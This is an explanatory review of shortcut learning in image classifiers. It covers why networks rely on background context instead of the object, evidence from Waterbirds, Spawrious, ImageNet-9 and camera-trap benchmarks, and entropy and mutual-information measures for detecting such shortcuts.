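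Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in real networks with a control set in which every picture appeared twice, once with a feature matching its label and once with one contradicting it. They then repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting copy. Repeating a picture can't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the set with repeats relied more on the misleading feature. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on small photographs.

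The rest of their answer is that real animals vary. In the worked example every bear has the same animal signal, but real bears differ in pose, size and colour, and a linear model needs larger weights to classify more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth in linear models of handwritten digits and photographs. The context doesn't vary in this way, so one modest weight on it can classify the whole matched majority, and the animal features are needed only for a few exceptions. They also prove that, with a context signal of size 1, the maximum-margin weight on the context approaches 1 as the exceptions disappear. Reversing the context then changes a margin of about 1 to about −1, so the picture is misclassified.

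A model can fit the exceptions without learning anything about animals. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear model trained on 1,000 examples. Each example had a perfectly reliable feature, a shortcut ten times as strong that was right 90% of the time, and 298 values of random noise. After 50,000 passes, the model's training error was almost zero, but it scored under 40% on a test set where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. The paper also proves that maximum-margin models rely more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature whenever the shortcut is strong enough, the exceptions are few and there is enough noise.

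Puli and colleagues propose training models to prefer equal margins instead of large ones. In their setting, a model that gives all its training examples the same margin can use only the reliable feature. This result depends on the exceptions in their training data. The worked example has no exceptions, and every training picture already has the same margin, 10k, so a preference for equal margins would not push the model away from using the context.

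All these theorems about margins are for linear models. For deep networks they support an analogy, which the experiments fit but do not prove.

### Most solutions may use the simple cue

The explanations so far depend on the path training takes. Scimeca and colleagues suggest another possibility, that most of the weight settings that fit the training data use the simple cue, so training is likely to find one of them.

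They first measured which cues networks prefer. Their main experiment used DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on black backgrounds, to which they added colour. Colour, shape, scale and orientation each took three values and were completely correlated in the training data. They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starts: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They measured each network's unbiased accuracy for each of the four cues.

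Scimeca and colleagues found that all three architectures scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for each of the other cues, as expected of networks that always follow colour. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When they left colour out, scale became the preferred cue. The ResNet result is the most relevant to the six animals because Bansal and colleagues also used a ResNet. It suggests a strong but not necessarily exclusive preference.

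To compare how common the solutions are, Scimeca and colleagues made networks that followed the unpopular cues by training on all combinations, labelled by the cue in question. They then shifted each network's weights by a random amount, retrained it, and checked which cue it followed. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had followed shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour as the shifts grew. They also traced a path of weight settings from a colour solution to an orientation solution, with almost no training error along the way. Networks on the path followed colour until close to the orientation end. Small changes to the weights also raised the error less around the colour solutions.

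Their explanation is that simple functions are more common. They cite a bound on the probability that random weights produce a function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Nobody can compute K exactly, so they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue's labels with less than 1% training error. It needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation even 273,000 weights weren't enough. This matches the order in which the ResNet preferred the cues.

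The match is suggestive, but it rests on only four cues, and the random shifts gave a slightly different order, with shape ahead of scale. The bound only limits how common a complicated function can be when weights are drawn at random. Training doesn't draw weights that way, so the bound alone can't show that training will settle on colour.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make description length into a more precise prediction. They treat training as a search for the shortest total description of the labels. For N training pictures, the cost of a rule is

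L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per picture needed to correct its imperfect predictions. A simple shortcut has a small L. If it is sometimes wrong its D is larger, so with enough pictures a more complicated but more accurate rule becomes cheaper.

They tested this with coloured handwritten digits, varying how reliable and how complicated the misleading cues were. For each version, they predicted how many training examples it would take for networks to switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is stronger evidence than a match in the order of four cues, although it comes from one family of artificial pictures.

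If the correlation is complete and the network can read the context perfectly, D is zero for both the animal rule and the context rule. The two rules then differ only in L, and N no longer matters. By this account, training on a million pictures of bears on grass would favour the context rule as much as training on a thousand would, as long as the context rule is simpler.

### Availability can outweigh predictive value

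When each class appears in only one context during training, the object and the context predict the label equally well. Hermann and colleagues asked whether a network can prefer a less predictive cue because it is easier to use. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

In one experiment, researchers generated data with two features and made one more available by multiplying its signal. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a multiplier of 64, they still did so when that feature predicted the label only 85% of the time. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where availability meant size, a ResNet-18 also relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to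 the label. Contexts usually fill more of a photograph than animals do, so these results are a direct reason to expect networks to rely on the context.

Hermann and colleagues also changed the availability of real backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and tested them on birds with the wrong background. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. Because they manipulated the supposed cause in a realistic network, these results are stronger evidence than a correlation between how available a feature is and how much a network relies on it.

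Their models with a nonlinear hidden layer showed a clear bias towards the more available feature, but their linear models showed little, which appears to contradict the worked example. The discrepancy probably comes from the data. Their two classes overlap, so no weights classify everything correctly, and the error has a minimum at some finite setting. If a signal is three times as strong, its best weight is a third as large, so its influence stays the same. In the worked example the classes don't overlap, so the weights grow forever, and the strength of the signals determines the direction of the weights. Networks in these experiments can usually fit their training pictures perfectly, which makes them closer to the worked example in this respect.

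They also prove a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. By their measure of sensitivity, linear networks have no bias towards available features, but networks with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, do. When two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the advantage, as in the worked example. The proof uses several approximations, and the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the proof shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

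### When the context is not the easier cue

All these accounts imply that a network should follow the animal if the animal is the easier cue. Dragutinović and colleagues studied a similar case with handwritten digits. Every training picture had one bright pixel in a position reserved for its digit, so the pixel and the digit were perfectly correlated across all ten classes. They then tested a small convolutional network on pictures whose pixel was in another digit's position.

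With stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the network followed the digit more often than the pixel, even when training lasted ten times as long. The pixel was a simple cue in the everyday sense, but a weak one. The network relied on the pixel more as the experimenters made it brighter.

They also trained the network with Muon, a newer method that rescales each update so that weak patterns grow as fast as strong ones. With the pixel at its original brightness, this network followed the pixel more often than the digit. The two networks had the same architecture and training pictures, so the same weight settings were available to both. The abundance of solutions therefore can't fully explain the preference, and how training moves through them must matter too.

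Which features are easy to learn also depends on the architecture. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to pictures from four datasets, at a position that indicated the class. The networks were almost perfect on test pictures with the patch and much worse without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks in between. Convolutional networks probably lost the least because they apply the same filters everywhere in a picture, which makes position harder to use. Higher learning rates increased the drop in accuracy in all three. Suhail and Sethi never moved the patch to another class's position, so some of the drop may have occurred because pictures without a patch differed from the training pictures.

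The six contexts of Bansal and colleagues probably differ in how easy they are to learn. Water and grass often cover much of a picture with a distinctive colour and texture. Dim light could be even easier, because a network can detect it from average brightness, and darkness also hides the bird. That advantage would shrink if the training program randomly varied the pictures' brightness, as many do. Autumn may amount to a few orange leaves behind a cat that fills the frame. "Outdoor" has no single appearance and overlaps with grass, so scenery alone can't always separate horses from bears. If these guesses are right, a network should rely on context more for dogs, bears and birds than for cats and horses, but an average over all six animals would not show this difference.

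The worked example also suggests that the contexts specific to each animal, which stayed in the training set, could matter a great deal. Suppose some training pictures have an animal signal of 1 and no context signal. To give these pictures a margin of 1, the animal weight must be at least 1, which is also enough for the pictures with context. The maximum-margin solution then puts no weight on the context, even though the context is never misleading in the training set. Real pictures are less helpful, because a network could learn another shortcut for them, such as the carriage for horses, instead of the animal.

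## How much accuracy is lost when animals leave their usual context?

A classifier trained with one context per class usually loses a good deal of accuracy when the contexts change, but it still does much better than the context rule. In the experiment closest to the six-animal design, average accuracy was 68.4% on a test where the context rule would score 50%. In other experiments, accuracy fell by anywhere from about 5 to over 30 percentage points.

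### Birds pasted onto land and water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by combining birds from CUB, a collection of photographs sorted by species, with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. *ExMap* (2024) explains that CUB comes with a mask marking which pixels belong to the bird, so each bird can be cut out and pasted onto a new scene.

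According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the class "waterbird" covers 17 kinds of seabird and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards. Every other bird is a "landbird". Water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of pictures in each combination:

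| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

A rule that predicts the class from the background misclassifies the 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. It gets exactly half of the test set right, because the test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

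Roder and Schweighofer measured how much the 240 counterexamples matter. They trained one ResNet-50 on all 4,795 pictures and another on only the 4,555 that follow the correlation, and repeated each experiment five times. They did the same with a vision transformer. The networks were pretrained, meaning their weights came from earlier training on a large picture collection instead of starting at random. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) also compares standard training on Waterbirds with 95% and 100% correlation.

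| | Average, with counterexamples | Average, without | Worst group, with | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer, ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Roder and Schweighofer, vision transformer | 90.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* | 90.7% | 74.8% | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Context rule | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the test pictures show birds on their usual background, so the averages understate how badly the networks did on the other half. If the ResNet-50 got every bird on its usual background right, an average of 68.4% means that it got only about 37% of the others right. With the counterexamples in training, the same calculation gives about 87%. Removing the counterexamples, which were 5% of the training pictures, therefore lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong background by about 50 points. The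 slightly smaller training set can't explain a drop that large.

A score of 37% is also worse than guessing, which gives 50% when there are two classes. A network that simply failed to recognise birds in unfamiliar places should have scored about 50%, so something in the pictures, probably the background, must have pushed it towards the wrong class. The unequal class sizes don't explain the low score, because over three quarters of the birds on the wrong background are landbirds, the larger class in training. A bias towards answering "landbird" would therefore have raised the score.

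The 2025 comparison found a smaller effect. Its averages imply about 50% accuracy on birds with the wrong background. That figure alone would not show whether the background misleads the classifier or merely hides the bird. Both experiments used standard training, so the size of the loss must depend on details such as the learning rate or when training stops.

Roder and Schweighofer may also have made their networks look better than they would be in practice. They tuned the training settings partly by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, and the standard validation set for Waterbirds has as many landbirds on water as on land. A developer who had only pictures of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water could not choose settings this way.

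### Fitting the exceptions without learning the birds

In the original experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained to convergence with standard settings labelled every training picture correctly, including all 240 counterexamples. On new pictures, its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. If it had learned to label the counterexamples by recognising the birds, it should have done much better on new pictures of the same kind. The 40-point gap suggests that it memorised at least some of the counterexamples individually.

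A network trained for only a short time scored 7.1% in the worst group of the training set and 6.7% in the worst group of the test set. It labelled almost every picture in that group by its background, as the context rule does. This is what one would expect if networks learn the easy cue first and the exceptions later. A much stronger penalty on large weights also kept the network from fitting the exceptions, and its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 21.3%.

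The fully trained network's average test accuracy of 97.3% is not comparable with the averages in the table, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set.

*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) varies the share of counterexamples in Waterbirds. With standard training, accuracy was 57.4% with 0.5% counterexamples, and rose only to 58.1% with 1%, 61.0% with 2% and 64.1% with 5%. The ordinary training set also has 5% counterexamples, but Roder and Schweighofer's ResNet-50 scored almost 30 points higher. Different networks or starting weights probably explain most of the difference. Including a few counterexamples therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

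Waterbirds is an imperfect stand-in for the six animals. It has only two classes, and habitat partly defines them, whereas nothing about a dog connects it with water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports that three landbird species, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, were labelled as waterbirds. Pasting is less of a concern than in many tests, because every bird is pasted onto its background, usual or not.

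### Dog breeds in each other's settings

Spawrious, the set of dog pictures by Lynch and colleagues, has four classes and no pasted animals. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text. Each description combined a breed with a place, a time of day and sometimes a fur colour and a pose. A second program wrote a caption for each picture, and they kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog". This gave them 3,168 pictures of each breed in each setting they used.

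In the one-to-one versions, each of the four breeds has its own usual setting, which appears in 97% of the breed's pictures in one training set and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures of all four breeds share one setting, the beach in the Easy and Hard versions and the desert in the Medium version.

Spawrious is a milder test than one context per class because all its breeds share one background, the beach. A network can't use the beach to tell the breeds apart, so on those pictures it has to use the dogs themselves. The shared pictures aren't counterexamples, since the beach isn't any breed's usual context, but they push the network towards using the animal, just as the pictures without a context signal do for the linear model in the worked example.

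At test time, every breed appears in a new setting. In Easy and Hard, this is always another breed's usual setting, so the context rule scores 0%. In Medium, three breeds appear in another breed's usual setting, but corgis appear in snow, which is not in the training pictures. The context rule gets the other three breeds wrong and could get corgis right only if it happened to label snow "corgi", so it scores at most 25%.

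| Version | Context rule | ResNet-18, Lynch and colleagues | ResNet-50, Lynch and colleagues | ResNet-50, Roder and Schweighofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 72.2% | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| Medium | 0–25% | 69.9% | 76.6% | 80.8% |
| Hard | 0% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 87.9% |

All these networks were pretrained. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 26 to 33 percentage points from the 98–99% it scored in the usual settings. But it still labelled about two thirds of the dogs correctly, while random guessing would get 25% right. Even if the setting caused every error, the network followed the context in at most 34% of the pictures.

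The errors suggest that the network relied on the setting. Lynch and colleagues show dachshunds in snow that it mistook for Labradors in the Hard version, and bulldogs on mountains that it labelled as dachshunds, the breed it had mostly seen there. Each breed had the same number of pictures, so the network could not have been favouring a more common one. These examples are consistent with classifying by setting, but they don't establish what share of all the errors arose that way.

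The newer results in the last column are considerably better. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* gives intermediate averages for standard training of 85.5% on Easy, 76.7% on Medium and 82.0% on Hard. The pictures didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the 2023 figures overstate how much accuracy a well-tuned network must lose on this test.

In the Medium version, Roder and Schweighofer's network got only 34.5% right for its worst breed, a serious failure that the averages hide. Since the four breeds have equal numbers of pictures, the other three must have averaged about 96%, so almost the whole loss fell on one breed. The loss could also be uneven across the six animals, whose contexts probably differ in how easy they are to learn.

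### When a setting narrows the choice to two classes

Lynch and colleagues also made many-to-many versions, in which the training pictures show two breeds only in two shared settings and the other two breeds only in two different ones. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on dirt and in the jungle, and Labradors and corgis only in snow and on the beach. A network can use the setting to narrow the choice to two breeds, but it needs the dog's appearance to tell those two apart.

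At test time the pairs of breeds exchange settings, so a network that always relied on the setting to choose the pair would get every picture wrong. The ResNet-18 scored 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0% on the Easy, Medium and Hard versions. Its Medium and Hard scores are well below those in the one-to-one versions, where training on the shared setting had encouraged the network to look only at the dog. Roder and Schweighofer's newer ResNet-50 again did better, scoring 93.0%, 80.4% and 74.9%.

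Roder and Schweighofer then applied the same design to generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Networks given standard training scored 37.9% overall and 9.5% in the worst group. Guessing would score 25%, so what the networks had learned about the vehicles was of little use when the settings changed.

Several differences could explain why classifiers did so much worse on the vehicles than on the dogs. The vehicle set has only 256 pictures per combination, about a twelfth as many as Spawrious. An SUV and a minivan may also be harder to tell apart than a bulldog and a corgi. Pretraining probably helped with the dogs too, because Lynch and colleagues pretrained their networks on ImageNet, and Xiao and colleagues count 116 of its classes as kinds of dog. A network that can already tell many breeds apart has much less to learn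 from the new training pictures.

### Objects on another class's background

Pretraining does not complicate the main experiments of Xiao and colleagues, who trained networks on their own nine-class dataset, ImageNet-9. The classes include vehicles and musical instruments as well as dogs, birds, fish and other animals, and each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

The researchers made three versions of the pasted pictures, with backgrounds from the object's own class, a random class, or the next class on their list. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested each network on all three. The bottom row of the table shows results for a network trained on background-only pictures.

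| Backgrounds in training | Tested on own-class backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds | Tested on next-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own class | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Random class | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Next class | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |
| Own class, no object | 45.8% | 17.1% | 11.5% |

The training set in the top row has close to one context per class, because every object has a background from its own class. Accuracy fell by 29 points when each object moved to the next class's background. The network trained on random backgrounds is a control. It was given the same kind of pasted pictures, and its accuracy hardly changed between the three tests. Rough edges and awkward combinations of object and scene therefore can't explain the drop, which must come from the pairing of classes with backgrounds in the training set.

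The third row shows that a network can learn to rely on backgrounds that don't suit the objects. This network was trained with every class on backgrounds that belong to a different class, and it was most accurate on that arrangement. Its accuracy fell by almost 30 points when the objects appeared on backgrounds of their own class, because it had learned to associate those backgrounds with other classes. The pairs chosen for the six animals, such as dogs with water, are also arbitrary.

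Neither network came close to relying entirely on context. A classifier that used only context would score 0% when every object is moved to a background paired with another class, and the network trained only on backgrounds scored 11.5%. But the backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are a weak guide to the class. Even when tested on backgrounds alone, that network classified only about half of the pictures correctly, since classes such as dogs and other carnivores can appear in similar places. Networks trained on ImageNet-9 therefore had to use the object to do well even in training. Grass and water are probably easier to tell apart, so a network trained on the six animals could rely on context more.

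The test may also slightly understate the loss, because any trace of the old background left on a cut-out object would still help the network in the top row identify the correct class.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect picture had this effect on about half of the non-insect objects. This is direct evidence that a background can determine the label even when the object is visible, although these backgrounds were chosen because they were misleading.

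Training on more ordinary photographs raised accuracy on all the pasted tests, but in a separate comparison, the size of the training set barely changed the gap between own-class and random backgrounds. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Networks pretrained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. These figures date from 2020, but Bersch and colleagues still found the effect in their 2026 tests.

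### Wild animals at new camera sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses unstaged pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a photograph when something warm or moving passes. Each camera always shows the same scene, and each site has its own mix of species, so a network can learn that a particular rock or bush usually goes with, say, coyotes.

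"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used pictures of animals from 20 sites in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes. A pretrained network was trained on 13,553 pictures from ten of the sites, then tested on pictures taken at those ten sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

| Error rate | Old sites | New sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
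| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in how common each animal was probably doesn't explain the increase. More training pictures from the old sites didn't help much. In an experiment with pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needs about 10,000 training pictures to reach the same error rate at new sites as it reaches at old sites with 500.

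Training a new network on pictures cropped to a rectangle around the animal roughly halved the difference in accuracy between old and new sites. A large difference remained, so scenery far from the animal can't be the whole cause. The relative increase in error from old to new sites was even larger for crops (140%) than for whole pictures (115%).

Cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to find it, which should help most in difficult pictures. Scenery therefore does not necessarily cause the other half. But a rectangular crop still contains some ground and vegetation, and it keeps the site's lighting, camera type and usual viewing angle. These are all context, so context could also explain part of the remaining difference.

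Some of the errors look unrelated to context. One network called a bobcat a cat in three consecutive pictures and mistook another bobcat, in an unusual pose, for a raccoon. Finding the animals was less of a problem than identifying their species. When Beery and colleagues trained networks to locate animals without regard to species, error was about 30% higher at new sites, but this increase almost disappeared when they combined pictures from the same sequence.

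In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested newer networks on automatically cropped animals from these sites. CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with text, scored 79.5% at old sites and 69.1% at new ones when fitted with a small trainable component. WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to camera-trap pictures, scored 91.7% and 84.5%. That is a drop of about 7 points, but it almost doubled the error rate, from 8.3% to 15.5%. In 2018, the error rate on cropped animals was 8.1% at old sites and 19.6% at new ones, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places appears to have narrowed since then.

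Comparisons between distant regions show larger drops in accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about context because the species change along with the scenery. Santamaria and colleagues also trained the CLIP-based network on pictures from the Serengeti, where it scored 84.8%. It scored 16.2% at the new American sites, which had 16 American classes in place of the 46 African ones. CLIP without the African training scored only 34.7% at the same American sites, so much of the fall is due to a harder task rather than something the network learned in Africa.

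*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) reports that a network trained on camera-trap pictures from the Southwest and iNaturalist photographs scored 27.6% on camera-trap pictures from Idaho. The change of context may not fully explain the low score, because the Idaho pictures include moose, elk and wolves, which the Southwestern cameras had never recorded.

### How directly the results show a context rule

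Waterbirds without its counterexamples provides the most direct evidence. Roder and Schweighofer changed only whether the training set included the 240 birds shown on the wrong background. Without those images, bird type and background were perfectly correlated in training, and the networks did worse than guessing when tested on birds with the wrong background. This is hard to explain unless the background was determining many of the answers.

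ImageNet-9 comes next. It has the best control, because the network trained on random backgrounds did equally well on all three tests. But its backgrounds are too varied to define one clear context per class, and a score of 45.4% with nine classes is well above chance. We can't tell from that score alone whether the wrong answers matched the background.

Spawrious provides less direct evidence, even though its contexts are clear and its test swaps them. The shared setting weakens the correlation between breed and context, and newer networks lose much less accuracy than the original ones. The main evidence that the networks learned a context rule is which wrong breeds they predicted.

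The camera traps are the most realistic test, but also the least specific about what causes the errors. The context rule makes no definite prediction at a new site because the scene was not in the training data. The scenery, lighting, camera and individual animals all change together, and cropping only partly separates their effects. A doubled error rate shows that the network depended on something particular to the old sites, but that may not have been the background.

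## Can the shortcut be seen inside the network without out-of-context pictures?

A direct test for a context rule requires pictures of animals outside their usual context, which a developer whose bears all stand on grass doesn't have. Bansal and colleagues instead looked for signs of the shortcut in the network's internal activity. Their measures rank networks well in simple experiments with digits. In the six-animal experiment, they also differ in the predicted direction, but this doesn't establish that the network followed the context.

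### Similar neurons and varied neurons

A neuron is a unit of the network that outputs a number, called its activation, for each picture. Bansal and colleagues hypothesise that in a network relying on one easy cue, each neuron's activation varies little from picture to picture, and different neurons have similar activations. In a network that memorises individual examples, activations should vary more and be less similar between neurons, because the network has to tell many pictures apart.

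The experimenters first saw this pattern in their toy problem with two concentric circles. When a plus or minus revealed each point's label, the neurons of a small network had nearly uniform activations. When they shuffled the labels, the activations became much more diverse.

Entropy measures how much one neuron varies, and mutual information measures how much two neurons have in common. Heuristic memorisation should produce low entropy and high mutual information, while example-level memorisation should produce high entropy and low mutual information. Neither measure uses the pictures' labels.

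### Two toy neurons

Suppose an experimenter shows six pictures to two networks and records the activations of two neurons, A and B, in each. In the first network, both activations are low for dogs in water and high for bears on grass. In the second, they follow no obvious pattern.

| Picture | A, first network | B, first network | A, second network | B, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in water 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
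| Dog in water 2 | 2 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Dog in water 3 | 5 | 4 | 78 | 83 |
| Bear on grass 1 | 100 | 97 | 22 | 18 |
| Bear on grass 2 | 98 | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Bear on grass 3 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 55 |

To compute a neuron's entropy, the experimenter divides its range of activations into bins of equal width and finds the share p_j of activations in each bin j. The entropy is

H = Σ p_j log(1/p_j).

With ten bins, half of A's activations in the first network fall in the lowest bin and half in the highest. A's entropy is therefore log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, and B's is the same. In the second network, each neuron's six activations fall in six different bins, so its entropy is log 6, or 1.79.

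Bansal and colleagues usually use 100 bins, for which the highest possible entropy is 4.61. With that many bins, all four toy neurons would have an entropy of 1.79, because no two activations of the same neuron would share a bin. Narrow bins are therefore informative only with many pictures. Because the bins are scaled to each neuron's range, entropy measures how evenly the activations spread over that range, regardless of its width. A neuron that varies between 0.50 and 0.51 can have the same entropy as one that varies between 0 and 100.

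Mutual information is the amount that one neuron's activation reveals about the other's:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the two activations taken together. Bansal and colleagues estimate it without bins, using a method from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. Each picture becomes a point with coordinates A and B, and the calculation has three steps:

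1. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in A and in B.
2. Count how many other points are closer than this in A alone (n_A) and in B alone (n_B).
3. Combine the counts for all S pictures: I = ψ(k) + ψ(S) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The values needed here are ψ(1) = −0.58, ψ(2) = 0.42 and ψ(6) = 1.71.

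Take k = 1 and the first dog in the first network. Its nearest neighbour is the second dog, which differs by 2 in A and 3 in B, so the distance is 3. Only the second dog is closer than 3 in A, and only the third dog is closer than 3 in B, so the first dog contributes ψ(2) + ψ(2), or 0.85. The average over all six pictures is 0.51, and the estimate is −0.58 + 1.71 − 0.51 = 0.62. This is close to log 2, the mutual information of two neurons that share a single distinction between two equally common cases.

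In the second network, pictures with similar values of A often have very different values of B. The counts are therefore larger, and their average contribution of 1.23 gives an estimate of −0.11. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error around zero, which is expected with only six pictures.

The formula that Bansal and colleagues print leaves out both "+ 1" terms. It matches the original only if each count includes the point itself.

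These calculations don't depend on what the neurons respond to. The first network would have the same activations, entropy and mutual information if its neurons responded to dogs and bears instead of water and grass. The measures can show that neurons make few distinctions, and mostly the same ones, but not what those distinctions are. They can indicate a shortcut only if classifying by context takes fewer or simpler features than recognising the animal.

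### The measurements on six animals

Bansal and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 networks from random starting weights on the unbalanced set, with one common context per animal, and others on a balanced set, with all the common contexts in equal numbers. Both sets kept the animals' specific contexts. The six classes had about 10,000 training pictures and 7,800 evaluation pictures. They trained each network for 25 passes through its training set and repeated the training with five random seeds.

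They then recorded activations after each of the network's four blocks of layers. Neurons in the networks trained on the unbalanced set had lower entropy in all four blocks, and more pairs of neurons had high mutual information. Both results are consistent with the hypothesis.

### Coloured digits and shuffled labels

The digit experiments provide stronger evidence because they vary the strength of the shortcut in steps. In Colored MNIST, a version of a standard handwritten-digit dataset, the network has to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The shortcut is colour, with green for the first group and red for the second. Bansal and colleagues trained three-layer networks at five strengths of this correlation, from 0 to 1, with ten seeds at each strength.

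The paper describes the strength as the share of training pictures that follow the pairing. A strength of 0 probably means that colour and label were unrelated, although taken literally it would mean a perfect reverse correlation, since there are only two colours.

As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy on validation pictures without the correlation fell, and so did entropy in all three layers. Entropy dropped most sharply when the correlation was complete. The share of neuron pairs with high mutual information rose. Unlike the animal experiment, this one includes a measured loss of accuracy alongside the change in activations.

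For example-level memorisation, they shuffled between none and all of the training labels. On the digits, shuffling a quarter of the labels was enough to raise entropy clearly. With more shuffling, entropy kept rising in the second and third layers but stayed level in the first. Mutual information fell. In DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, entropy rose clearly only after they shuffled a large share of the film review labels. They suspect pretraining helped it keep learning the real task despite some wrong labels.

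They also ranked the networks by average entropy and average mutual information, and compared these rankings with more direct measures of performance. They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

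| Experiment | Compared with | τ, entropy | τ, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Validation accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews with telltale adjectives | Validation accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Occupation from a biography | Ease of extracting gender from the network | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gap in true positive rate between genders | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Digits with shuffled labels | Validation accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
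| Film reviews with shuffled labels | Validation accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A perfect score for Colored MNIST means all ten pairs among five strengths were in the right order. Agreement was much weaker for the biographies, and close to zero for one comparison. The biographies are the most natural test, since women and men are unevenly distributed across occupations without any intervention. The six animals don't appear in the ranking; with only a balanced and an unbalanced training set to compare, there would be one pair to rank.

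Bansal and colleagues checked whether simpler measures, such as the overall size of a network's weights, would work as well as average entropy. On Colored MNIST, average entropy had a correlation of 0.96 with validation accuracy but only 0.31 to 0.58 with three measures of weight size. With shuffled digit labels, its correlations with those three measures were 0.96 to 0.99. Entropy therefore seems to capture something beyond weight size when the network learns a shortcut, but little beyond it when the network memorises examples.

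### Did the unbalanced network follow the context?

Bansal and colleagues say the network trained on the unbalanced set is "likely" to learn the mapping from context to animal. They don't report how accurately either network labelled the animals, so the experiment doesn't show directly that this network learned the mapping.

The losses on Waterbirds and other collections make the inference plausible, but a correlation in the training data isn't always harmful. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that relatively small amounts of bias sometimes improved accuracy on a fair test set, and suggests that an easy cue can help training find a better solution. The correlation becomes harmful when the easy cue outweighs the features that define the class, which is more likely with six animals that each have a single common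 context. Even so, the specific contexts gave the network other ways to predict the label.

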